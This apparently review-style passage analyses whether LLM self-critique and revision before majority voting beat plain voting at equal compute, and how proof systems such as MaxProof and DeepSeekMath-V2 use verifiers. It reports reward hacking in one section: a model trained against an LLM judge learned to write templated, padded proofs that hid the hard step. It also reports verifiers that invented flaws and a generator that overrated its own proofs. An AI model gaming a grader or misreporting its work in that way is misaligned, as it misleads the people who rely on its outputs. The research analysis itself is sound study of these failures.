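The large models gained almost nothing on their own but passed most problems once they knew what was missing, so they could evidently fix many faults that they did not find. Llama-3.1-8B still failed 70 per cent of the problems with the most detailed help, so finding the fault was only part of its difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 per cent fewer reasoning tokens after its opening answer, similar to the shortened thinking that Gu and colleagues observed in revisions.

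These results help explain why the answer key helped Self-Refine so little. The key showed only that an answer was wrong, whereas the checklist shows what a right answer must contain. This suggests that a strong policy model gains much less from a critic's verdict than from a precise statement of the fault, which the vague critiques in Tang and colleagues' first attempt did not provide.

The guided results are an upper limit on what a real critic could achieve, particularly in mathematics. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had language models write the checklist from the reference answer and then edited it themselves. An item may therefore reveal a step or a value that a critic would have to work out. The grader uses the same checklist, so a model that adds what the items list will pass. Adding a missing point to a law essay is probably easier than repairing a derivation that went wrong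 at the start.

Lee and colleagues also gave models only half of the checklist items. The models largely fixed the faults they were told about and continued to struggle with the others. One remaining error in a competition problem usually means a wrong final answer, so a critic that finds only some of the faults may leave the score unchanged.

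## Does revising every sample before the vote beat voting alone?

Revising every sample before the vote can beat voting alone, even when the plain vote uses about as much computation. The good evidence for this comes from experiments in which a trained critic or scorer helped a weak policy model. When models criticised their own samples, the most direct test found no gain over a plain vote. The largest reported gain, from 29.4 to 58.0 per cent on MATH-500, comes from comparing 104 model calls with eight, and better formatting may explain much of it.

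### How revision changes a vote

In the combined method, the policy model samples N solutions, the critic comments on each one, the policy model revises each solution using the critique of that solution, and a program returns the most common revised answer. The solutions stay independent of one another.

The repair and breakage formula from earlier applies to each question separately. If the right answer has a share p_r of the samples, its share after one round of revision is

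$$p_r' = p_r + (1-p_r)\,dh - p_r\,fb$$

On the question where 40 per cent of samples are right and 45 per cent share one wrong answer, a large plain vote fails. Revising every sample first, at the example rates (dh = 0.24 and fb = 0.10), raises the right answer's share to 40 + 14.4 − 4 = 50.4 per cent. That is more than all the wrong answers together, so a large vote now returns the right answer almost every time, whereas a single revised solution would be right only about half the time.

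By the same mechanism, revision can also turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Suppose the right answer leads the most popular wrong answer by 45 per cent to 40, but the critic often misses the popular mistake. It flags 20 per cent of wrong solutions and 60 per cent of right ones, with the same skill at revising. The right answer's share then falls to 34.8 per cent. If wrong solutions that revision fails to correct keep their answers, the popular wrong answer retains at least 37.6 per cent and wins the vote.

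Revising all N samples before voting uses N times as many tokens as refining a single answer. With the token lengths given earlier, eight samples, all revised, use as many tokens as 20 unrevised samples if the critiques are short and 44 if they are long. At small budgets, the extra unrevised samples may improve accuracy more than revision would. At large budgets, the accuracy of plain voting has usually levelled off, so revision does better if it raises that level at all.

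### A trained critic and a weak policy model

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for revising every sample before the vote in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*. For their policy model, they fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B on the training solutions of GSM8K and MATH and on about 8,000 revisions written by GPT-4. With one solution per problem, it solved 54.8 per cent of GSM8K and 17.2 per cent of MATH.

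Xi and colleagues needed wrong solutions to train the critics. They had Llama-3-8B produce them in three ways: by sampling until it made a mistake, by raising the temperature after a chosen step, and by inserting a particular kind of error into a correct solution. GPT-4o then checked the solutions step by step and explained the first mistake, using a reference solution or the location of the error. The policy model revised its solution ten times under each critique, and the researchers kept the critique only if more than three revisions were right. They fine-tuned critics with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the resulting 76,321 critiques.

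They then compared votes over K revised solutions with votes over K plain ones. Because revision takes extra computation, they also plotted plain votes over 2K and 3K samples. Accuracy from plain voting levelled off quickly and did not catch up even with three times the samples. Voting over revised solutions led by 12.4 points on GSM8K and 14.8 on MATH.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one answer and for a vote over five.

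| Policy model | Procedure | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Solutions only | 54.8 | 54.5 | 17.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuned | With critic and revision | 63.3 | 75.4 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Trained to revise without a critique | With revision | 60.1 | 67.2 | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Trained with the critic's help | Solutions only | 75.5 | 80.1 | 31.3 | 35.1 |
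| Trained with the critic's help | With critic and revision | 75.8 | 82.8 | 31.4 | 36.8 |

The plain vote did slightly worse than one solution, so this policy model gave voting very little to work with. With the critic, one revision gained 7 points on MATH and the vote gained 15, which is the leverage described above. (On GSM8K, the gain in the vote is 20.9 points by these figures, although the paper's text gives 10.9.)

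The third row suggests that much of this gain does not need a critique. Xi and colleagues trained the policy model in that row on the same revisions with the critiques removed. After one revision it scored 24.2 per cent on MATH, against 24.3 with the critic. Its majority vote over five samples rose from 16.6 per cent with plain solutions to 26.1 with revised ones, about two thirds of the gain with the critic. The critic adds the remaining 4.6 points on MATH and 8.2 on GSM8K.

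For the last two rows, Xi and colleagues used the critic during training. The policy model attempted the training questions ten times, the critic commented on the wrong attempts, and the correct revisions joined the training data. After this training, the policy model's plain vote reached 35.1 per cent on MATH, above the 30.7 per cent from using the critic at test time. Adding the critic to this stronger model at test time gained 1.7 points on MATH and 2.7 on GSM8K, but required generating about three times as many texts. These rows have no plain vote over 15 samples, so the small gains may disappear when both methods generate the same number of texts.

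### How many right answers the critics broke

Xi and colleagues report helpfulness but no breakage rate. They define helpfulness as a critic's ability to help the policy model correct a wrong solution, so it is the repair rate dh, the share of wrong answers that revision turns into right ones.

We can estimate how many right answers the revision made wrong from the repair rate and the accuracy before and after. With GPT-4o as critic, the policy model repaired 30.9 per cent of its wrong answers on MATH. It started with 82.8 per cent of answers wrong, so the repairs alone would have added 25.6 points and raised accuracy from 17.2 to 42.8 per cent. The reported accuracy is 40.0 per cent, so the revision must have made 2.8 points' worth of right answers wrong, about one in six of those that were right at first. The same calculation works for every critic on MATH.

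| Critic | Right verdicts | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy with no breakage | Reported accuracy | Implied share of right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.3 | 14.3 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Trained, 8B | 75.7 | 16.2 | 30.6 | 24.3 | 37 |
| Trained, 70B | 82.3 | 23.9 | 37.0 | 33.9 | 18 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.6 | 26.2 | 38.9 | 36.0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 30.9 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 16 |

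The estimate would be too high if Xi and colleagues counted repairs only among the wrong answers the critic flagged, but their wording does not suggest they did. On GSM8K, the implied breakage is about 10 per cent for the 8B critic and 4 to 5 per cent for the others.

High breakage did little harm here because the policy model had few right answers to lose. By the break-even formula, one-shot refinement at the 8B critic's rates on MATH would help only a model that starts below about 30 per cent accuracy. At GPT-4o's rates, the threshold is about 65 per cent. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 51.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the policy model. A stronger policy model would probably also repair more wrong answers, so the 30 per cent threshold is a reason for caution but may be too low for such a model.

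GPT-4o and the trained 70B critic raise a different problem, which Ma and Zhang's helpers also raised. GPT-4o's comments brought the policy model to 40.0 per cent on MATH, but the smaller GPT-4o mini scores 70.2 per cent on its own, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The 70B critic's comments brought the policy model to 33.9 per cent, but the base version of Llama-3-70B scores 42.5 per cent alone. Anyone who can run those critics would do better to have them answer the questions directly. The 8B critic is the fair test because it is no larger than the model it helps.

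### Hard questions, and the order of revisions

Almost all the gains from the critic came on questions that the policy model usually got wrong. Xi and colleagues measured difficulty by sampling 100 solutions to each question and sorting the questions into five levels by how many of the 100 were right. The critic added very little on easy questions, partly because a question that the model nearly always gets right has few wrong solutions to repair.

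They also took 1,000 samples per question and compared the votes with and without the critic. Without it, many questions resembled the earlier example, where the right answer had about 40 per cent of the samples and one wrong answer had about 45. The critic reduced the popular wrong answer's share and increased the right answer's, and majority voting then chose the right answer on many of these questions.

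The model could instead revise a single solution repeatedly, with the critic commenting on each revision. Xi and colleagues compared K separate triples of solution, critique and revision with a chain of one solution followed by K rounds of critique and revision. The chain's final answer was the least accurate, because late revisions sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. Voting over all the answers in the chain was less accurate than voting over the separate triples when K was small, but became more accurate as K grew, especially on MATH. The chain also requires less generation, with 21 texts at K = 10 compared with 30 for the separate triples.

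That result conflicts with Gu and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models, where voting within each chain did not raise accuracy. Two plausible reasons for the difference are that the trained critic supplies new information at every step and that the policy model is very weak.

Smaller critics can help larger policy models. Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 critic with 3 billion parameters and paired it with fine-tuned policy models of 1.5 to 14 billion. The critic helped all of them on MATH, but on GSM8K the benefit became marginal for the larger models. The gains were bigger when the critic reviewed only solutions that were wrong according to the answer key, which again suggests that false alarms reduce the benefit of critique.

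### Self-critique on every sample

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues dropped the trained critic in *Refining Over Resampling*. One model does every step, without extra training or outside information. It samples eight solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and takes each through four rounds. In each round the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result, and writes a correction, even if it found no error. This takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, while the vote in the main comparison uses eight samples and takes eight calls.

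The tests covered four open models on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American contest), OlympiadBench and MATH-500. Averaged over the benchmarks, the revised vote beat the plain vote with every model. Across the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, it won 18, tied one and lost one. Its lead was less consistent over a second baseline, in which a 32-billion-parameter reward model picks the best of the eight samples. With Llama-3.1-8B, the revised vote beat this baseline on two benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two.

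Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale the plain vote up to the same compute. Instead they report a compute-normalised gain, which divides the extra accuracy by the extra compute:

$$\eta = \frac{10^3\,(a_{\text{revised}} - a_{\text{baseline}})}{C_{\text{revised}} - C_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here a is the average accuracy in per cent and C is the compute in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) for the tokens a model reads and writes. The table compares the revised vote with the plain vote over eight samples. The last column is an estimate from their figures, assuming that eight samples take eight times the compute of one greedy solution.

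| Policy model | Vote over 8 | Revised vote | Extra TFLOPs | η | Compute of the revised vote, in plain votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 2,624 | 2.1 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 728 | 17.1 | 274 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 2,184 | 3.4 | 172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 24.9 | 3,257 | 1.4 | 186 |

A positive η shows only that the method scored higher and used more compute, so it cannot replace a comparison at equal compute. It also favors small models, because each token of a 1.5B model takes about a fifth of the FLOPs of a 7B model's token. The same formula can measure the step most users would take first, from one greedy solution to a vote over eight. That step gained 5.8, 7.3, 21.5 and 9.7 points per 1,000 TFLOPs for the four models in the table's order. Voting gained more per FLOP than the method for three of the four, but its returns shrink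 as samples are added, so these rates do not show what a vote over 100 samples would gain.

More rounds did not reliably help. On AMC, Ministral-8B scored 42.5 per cent in the standard setting, 45.0 with eight samples and only two rounds (56 calls), and 42.5 with five samples and three rounds (50 calls). Most AMC scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 questions, so the 2.5-point difference would be one question.

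### Repairs and breakages over four rounds

Bilal and colleagues counted the questions on which each round of revision corrected a wrong majority answer or made a right one wrong. Their curves show corrections continuing through all four rounds, with fewer changes from right to wrong.

Bilal and colleagues compared the answer in each single solution just before the critique with the answer just after the correction. The results for single solutions were worse. Models changed their answers most often in the early rounds, and for some models and rounds the corrections introduced more errors than they fixed. They argue that voting compensates for this, because the scattered new errors seldom outvote the remaining right answers. This is possible, but the comparison leaves out the first step of each round, in which the model rewrites its solution before any critique, and some of the improvement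 may come from that rewriting.

The worked example from Bilal and colleagues shows how hard it is to credit the critique. The question is a geometry problem with the answer 28°. One of the eight solutions gave 28° in every round, so the critique did not correct its answer. Bilal and colleagues nevertheless present it as a success for self-critique, in which the critic found a flaw in the second round and the model rebuilt its argument. The critique proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The revised solution did not use that equation. It placed the equal angles of an isosceles triangle at the wrong corners and reached 28° by luck. Five of the eight solutions finished at 28°. Another was right in the second and third rounds but went wrong in the fourth, and the critic did not flag the error.

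### The jump from 29.4 to 58.0 per cent

The largest gain came from Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, where plain voting over eight samples scored 29.4 per cent and voting after revision scored 58.0. When Bilal and colleagues had the model revise its solutions without a critique, it still reached 55.6 per cent. The critique therefore added 2.4 of the 28.6 points, while increasing the number of calls from 72 to 104. On the same benchmark, it added 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

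The starting score is also suspiciously low. The table compares MATH-500 scores from Bilal and colleagues with single-solution MATH scores from the developers' reports, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024).

| Policy model | One solution | Vote over 8 | Revised vote | One solution, developers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 58.0 | 35.0 (base), 55.2 (Instruct) |
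| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 51.9 (Instruct) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 83.6 |

Prompts and question sets differ between these sources, so gaps of a few points mean little. For the 1.5B model, the gap is 9 points from the base version and 29 from the Instruct version. Bilal and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but after 104 calls their model was about as accurate as the Instruct version is with one solution. Mirzaei's plain vote over eight samples from the Instruct version also scored 58.0 per cent, on 150 MATH-500 questions.

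Format repair would explain this pattern, including the rise without a critique, because any second prompt gives the model another chance to write its answer in a form the grading program accepts. The program strips spaces, one pair of outer braces and trailing zeros, and then compares the two strings, so it would mark a correct answer of 0.5 wrong if the reference answer were 1/2.

Bilal and colleagues do not report how many answers their program could not read, so format repair is still a possible explanation. Counting unreadable answers before and after revision, as Chen, Qu and Wang did for self-critique, would test this. The other three models gained much less on MATH-500, between 2.6 and 6.6 points. Even these figures need some care, because the 65.78 per cent that Bilal and colleagues report for Ministral-8B would mean 328.9 correct answers out of 500.

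### Revising only the doubtful questions

If revision helps with hard questions but can harm answers to easy ones, a program could try to tell them apart. *MAGICORE* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tries this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each model samples 40 solutions, and two trained 7-billion-parameter scorers grade them, one scoring the whole solution and the other scoring every step.

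A question counts as easy if it passes either of two tests, and it must satisfy both scorers to pass. The first test is whether solutions with the most common answer score above the average for the question. The second is whether the scores concentrate on one answer, which the program measures with the entropy H of the score-weighted answers:

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(1-H)}}$$

A question passes if C is at least 0.5, which means that H is at most 1. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 in bits or 0.69 in natural units, so it passes in either case. The method therefore revises answers only when they are more scattered than that.

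For easy questions, the program takes a vote weighted by the scores. For hard ones, the policy model reads each solution with its step scores on a scale from 0 to 10, comments on the low-scoring steps without proposing a new solution, and then revises the solution. The whole-solution scorer keeps the best 40 of the 80 old and new solutions, and the program takes a weighted vote over them. This runs for up to three rounds.

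The results below are for Llama-3-8B with one round of revision, on 500 MATH questions and on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Method | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 120 | 40.6 | 63.0 |
| Score-weighted vote over 40 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Revise every question | 38.8 | 60.9 |
| Revise hard questions, self-critique without scores | 44.4 | 65.9 |
| Revise hard questions, random step scores | 43.8 | 66.4 |
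| Revise hard questions, real step scores | 46.0 | 67.3 |

Revising every sample did worse than the plain vote on both benchmarks. On MATH, the full method beat the plain vote by 5.4 points, of which 3.4 came from weighting the votes and 2.0 from revision. Self-critique without scores added 0.4 points to the weighted vote, or two questions in 500, even though the scorers had already chosen which questions to revise. The step scores made the comments useful. When random scores replaced them, revision gained nothing on MATH, although it still gained 1.7 points on MMLU.

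Llama-3-8B could not pick out the hard questions itself, and rated every problem as easy when Chen and colleagues asked how confident it was. The scorers' choices better matched the difficulty levels that people had assigned to the MATH problems. With the middle level left out, 86 per cent of the questions that the scorers called hard were at the two hardest levels, and the scorers identified 68 per cent of the questions at those levels.

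A second round raised accuracy on MATH to 47.2 per cent and a third raised it to 47.8, but fourth and fifth rounds added almost nothing. With GPT-3.5, a plain majority vote over 120 samples scored 51.2 per cent, compared with 57.2 for one round of the full method and 58.6 for three.

### Which gains survive equal cost

Chen and colleagues also ran the plain combined method as a baseline. The model wrote 40 solutions and applied Self-Refine to each one, and a majority vote then picked the answer. This is the cleanest equal-compute test of self-critique before a vote, because one round produces 120 texts, as many as a vote over 120 samples. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

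| Method | Texts | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 40 | 40 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| 40 samples, one round of Self-Refine, vote | 120 | 69.6 | 75.8 |
| 40 samples, three rounds of Self-Refine, vote | 280 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Vote over 120 | 120 | 70.8 | 77.1 |

Self-critique raised or lowered the vote's accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The result was always less accurate than a plain vote over 120 samples, even after three rounds that produced more than twice as many texts. The differences are small and Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but the test provides no evidence that self-critiquing every sample helps.

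The full method beats the plain vote, but it uses more compute than its reported sample count suggests. It averages 55 solutions per question after one round, which means about three in eight questions went to revision. That is less than half the 120 solutions in the plain vote, but it leaves out the comments. If a comment is as long as a solution, the policy model writes about 70 texts per question, still fewer than 120. But it also reads solutions and comments before each revision, and the two scorers read all 55 solutions. Including everything the models read and write, one round takes about as many FLOPs as a plain vote over 210 solutions.

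The full method's extra compute does not undo its gain over plain voting, because Llama-3-8B's plain vote on MATH had stopped improving at about 40 samples. The gain from revision is less certain. It is 2.0 points on MATH, or ten questions. A weighted vote needs the same scorers but no comments or revisions, and Chen and colleagues did not test one with as much compute as the full method.

Xi and colleagues' 3K-sample voting curve matches the number of texts, not the number of tokens, and a critic that comments on every step may well write more than the solution contains. Their gain still holds, because the plain vote had levelled off and more samples would hardly have changed the result. They did not test a screened vote, which would use the same critic's verdicts without using compute for revisions. In RefCritic, a screened vote beat a plain vote of the same size on every benchmark.

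Bilal and colleagues did not run the plain vote needed for comparison, which would use about 50 to 270 samples, depending on the model. Other experiments suggest that this vote would close part of the gap. In RefCritic, increasing the plain vote from eight samples to 64 helped Qwen-14B on AIME 2025 but hardly at all on AIME 2024. If Bilal and colleagues' models behaved similarly, the average gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points for the three larger models would shrink but might not vanish. The 1.5B model's gain is too large for extra votes to explain, and for that model the number of unreadable answers matters more than the compute.

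## What happens when the answer is a proof and cannot be counted?

Majority voting cannot choose between proofs, so a language model or a proof-checking program has to judge them. Systems that revise proofs and have a strict judge check them now reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most of their developers did not compare revision with using the same amount of computation to write new proofs. The closest comparisons available favour revision, whereas most comparisons on questions with a final answer do not.

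### Why a vote has nothing to count

Proofs are hard to count by matching their text, because two correct proofs of a theorem may use different lemmas, and even two versions of one argument seldom match word for word. Counting conclusions does not help either, because a question that begins "Prove that" already states the conclusion. If the AIME question in the worked example had asked for a proof that the sum is 70, all five samples would have ended in 70, including the three that went wrong.

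The judge's errors also have different consequences for proofs. When a revision replaces the original answer, a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Proof systems usually keep every draft, so a false alarm only delays the search, but a mistaken acceptance can end it with a wrong proof.

### MaxProof, step by step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a system built on MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The same model writes, checks, revises and ranks proofs, with a different prompt for each job:

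1. The model writes 32 proofs independently.
2. It checks each proof four times, listing errors and giving a score from 0 to 7. The proof keeps its lowest score and the critique that came with it. The model also summarises the proof's approach and main fault.
3. If two proofs have the full 7 points, the search stops. Otherwise the program picks the four best imperfect proofs, skipping any that share a long opening with one already picked.
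4. The model revises each of the four in two ways. A patch repairs the listed errors and keeps the rest. A rewrite treats the errors as a sign that the route is blocked and tries another. Both prompts include the summaries of the other proofs.
5. The model checks the eight new proofs, which join the pool, and the program returns to step 3 for at most ten rounds.
6. The four top-scoring proofs meet in a tournament. For each pair, the model votes three times on which proof is more correct.

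A full MaxProof run produces 112 proofs and 448 checks per problem. The IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) each have six problems worth seven points, for a total of 42. MaxProof scored 35 on IMO 2025 and 36 on USAMO 2026, while a single proof per problem from the same model scored 27 and 26.

### Why the verifier errs towards rejection

Chen and colleagues trained M3's predecessor, M2, by reinforcement learning, with one language-model judge scoring its proofs to set the reward. The scores rose, but the model had learned to write proofs that scored well, whether or not they were correct. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and over 80 per cent followed the same template. Phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared in place of the hard step. When a separate judge reread 30 proofs with perfect scores, it rated five correct, 15 partly correct and ten wrong.

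For M3, three judges scored each proof, and the lowest score became the reward. This strictness made sense because accepting a wrong proof teaches the model to write more like it, while rejecting a correct one wastes only one attempt among many. Chen and colleagues then trained M3 to reproduce the strictest judge's critique. Identifying the right errors accounted for 70 per cent of the reward and giving the right verdict for 30 per cent, so the model could not score well by guessing verdicts.

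Strict checking matters at test time too, because correct proofs of hard problems are rare. Suppose five of 100 drafts are correct, and a check accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. On average it accepts 4.5 correct proofs and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong. If four independent checks must all accept a proof, about 3.3 correct proofs pass and almost no wrong ones do. Checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors, so the real benefit is smaller.

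The separate judge also made mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Problem 5 of IMO 2010, six boxes each hold one coin. One permitted move takes a coin from a box and puts two in the next, and another takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The task is to determine whether these moves can empty the first five boxes and leave a certain enormous number of coins in the last, and the correct answer is yes. M2 answered yes with a faulty argument that earned full marks in training. The separate judge rightly objected to the gaps, but it also claimed that the answer was no because a weighted sum of the coins (weights 1, 2, 4 and so on) never changes modulo 2011. In fact, taking one coin from the first box and putting two in the second changes the sum by −1 + 4 = 3. The paper presents the judge's claim as correct. A model that revised its proof to satisfy this critique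 would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### How much of MaxProof's gain came from revision

Chen and colleagues did not run the decisive test, which would be to generate 112 fresh proofs per problem and put them through the same checks and tournament. They did record the best score in the pool after each round, which separates the first 32 drafts from the revisions. The table gives totals out of 42.

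| Contest | One proof | Best of the first 32 | Best after revision | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

On USAMO 2026, the first 32 drafts already contained proofs worth 36 points, the same as the final score. Revision improved the best proof only on Problem 2, from 2 points to 6 in round eight, but the tournament then chose a 2-point proof whose style the model preferred. Chen and colleagues argue that 32 samples alone would add far fewer than 10 points, but on this contest a perfect selector could have matched the final score using only the first 32 drafts.

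On IMO 2025, revision added 11 points to the score of the best of 32 drafts. On Problem 5, for example, fixing one lemma completed the proof. The starting score is uncertain, though, because it is lower than the score for a single proof, so the two scores must come from different runs or different grading.

It is also unclear whether the verifier saw a reference solution. The algorithm passes the verifier only the problem and the proof, but the published prompt template has a place for one. If the verifier had a reference solution during the contests, the scores would overstate what MaxProof can do on a problem without a known solution.

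### The systems before it

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a solution, improves it once, and then goes through rounds of checking and correction. The checking prompt separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks support. An optional step rereads the list of errors and deletes false alarms. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row.

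Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The baseline came from *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions. It had each model write 32 solutions and choose one for human graders. The chosen solutions earned 31.6 per cent of the points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 per cent for Grok-4 and 38.1 per cent for GPT-5. The budgets do not match, because Huang and Yang ran their pipeline as many times as it took to get a correct solution. They did not report the total computation.

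Part of the gain may come from extra thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 per call, and Huang and Yang found that it used nearly all of them on its first attempt. The improvement step gives it up to 32,768 more, which may help it as extra steps helped the models in Sharma and Chopra's experiment. Giving the fresh solutions the same extra tokens would separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of refinement.

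In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding only the score meant that the verifier could grade a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors exist, and added its feedback to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

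Shao and colleagues also found that a proof generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They based about a quarter of the generator's reward on honest self-assessment. The trained model then revised its own proofs up to seven times on 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024, and the average score rose as they allowed more revisions. The verifier that had supplied the training reward also gave these scores, and it may miss the same errors as the generator.

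For contests, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and writes 512 revisions. It can run up to 16 rounds, which allows more than 8,000 proofs per problem. The system solved five of six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues did not publish a comparison of this process with writing 8,000 fresh proofs, or of eight fresh proofs with one proof and seven revisions.

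Aletheia applies the same loop to research mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, built it on Google's Gemini Deep Think, with separate components that write, check and revise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it also searches the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist and uses outside tools to check calculations. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) credits Aletheia with autonomous solutions to four open questions from the Erdős problems, a collection of more than 1,200 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These solutions show that the loop can solve open problems, but not whether revision took less computation than repeated attempts would have.

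### The nearest thing to an equal-budget test

Nvidia's system has the most detailed measurements. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model: the released model, one with extra training on example proofs, and one trained with reinforcement learning. They write 384 proofs per problem. The two specially trained versions then each check every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 checks rate it complete and correct. If none passes, the three models write 192 revisions per round, for at most eight rounds in all.

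The system took part officially in IMO 2026 and scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off. It solved four problems, three with proofs drafted in the opening round and one with a proof from the first round of revision.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested their acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a development set. A jury of three outside models decided which proofs were correct. The rates are percentages.

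| Verifier | Verdicts needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Trained on example proofs | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both specially trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both specially trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Both specially trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The chosen rule accepted 2 of the 177 wrong proofs and rejected 100 of the 123 correct ones. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better.

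Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong if they share the same error. One of the two wrong proofs relied on a false symmetry and deserved no marks, but all three versions gave it full marks in all eight of their checks. At IMO 2026, both Nvidia's verifier and the outside jury estimated a score of about 32, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

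The runs that compared revision with fresh proofs used the reinforcement-learning version on 30 development problems. The table gives the jury's total score, out of 210, for the top-ranked proofs of all 30 problems.

| What the system wrote for each problem | Points |
|---|---|
| 128 fresh proofs | 135 |
| 256 fresh proofs | 139 |
| 128 fresh proofs, plus 64 from the version trained on examples | 159 |
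| 128 fresh proofs, then up to seven rounds of 128 revisions | 180 |

Doubling the number of fresh proofs added four points. Seven rounds of revision bring the total to at most 1,024 proofs, which is three doublings of 128. If each doubling added four points, 1,024 fresh proofs would score about 147, well short of 180. This estimate extrapolates from one doubling, and Moshkov and colleagues did not test 1,024 fresh proofs.

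Two features of the experiment favour revision. The revision run checked each proof up to 64 times, while the fresh proofs were ranked using eight checks. The second and more important feature is the choice of problems. Moshkov and colleagues sorted candidate problems by difficulty using an earlier run of the whole loop, and ten of the 30 are problems that the earlier run solved only after two or more rounds of revision. Problems that revision can solve are therefore overrepresented. Some gap may remain with a fairer choice of problems, but the 33-point figure is unreliable.

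In the third row, 64 proofs from a second version of the model added 24 points, six times as many as another 128 proofs from the first version, which used about the same number of tokens. New proofs help more when they come from a model that fails on different problems.

### Lean as a critic

Lean is a programming language in which a theorem and its proof are both code. Its compiler checks every step and returns an error message wherever one fails. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but a finished proof must not contain it.

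A language-model critic can object to a correct proof, but Lean never reports a fault in a valid formal proof (though a check may run out of time). It also misses no gap. In the terms of the break-even formula, the false-alarm rate f is 0 and the detection rate d is 1, so one round gives

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,h$$

As before, a is the starting accuracy and h is the repair rate. The loop stops once Lean accepts a proof, so revision cannot break a correct proof and can only help. The remaining question is whether revising takes less compute than starting again.

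Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested such a loop on open problems. In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently. Each edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's errors and edits again. If the proof still has gaps when an episode ends, the copy adds a note on what it learned and starts the next episode from the same file.

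The full agent can also send a gap in a proof to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean, and its copies share a pool of partial proofs. Lean cannot rank unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search favours the highly rated ones.

The full agent attempted 353 Erdős problems that already had Lean statements and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars of computation per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested the basic agent on only those nine. It solved them all, at a higher cost on the hardest, but it is unknown whether it could have solved any of the other 344.

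Such success rates are typical for open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Both solutions had formal proofs.

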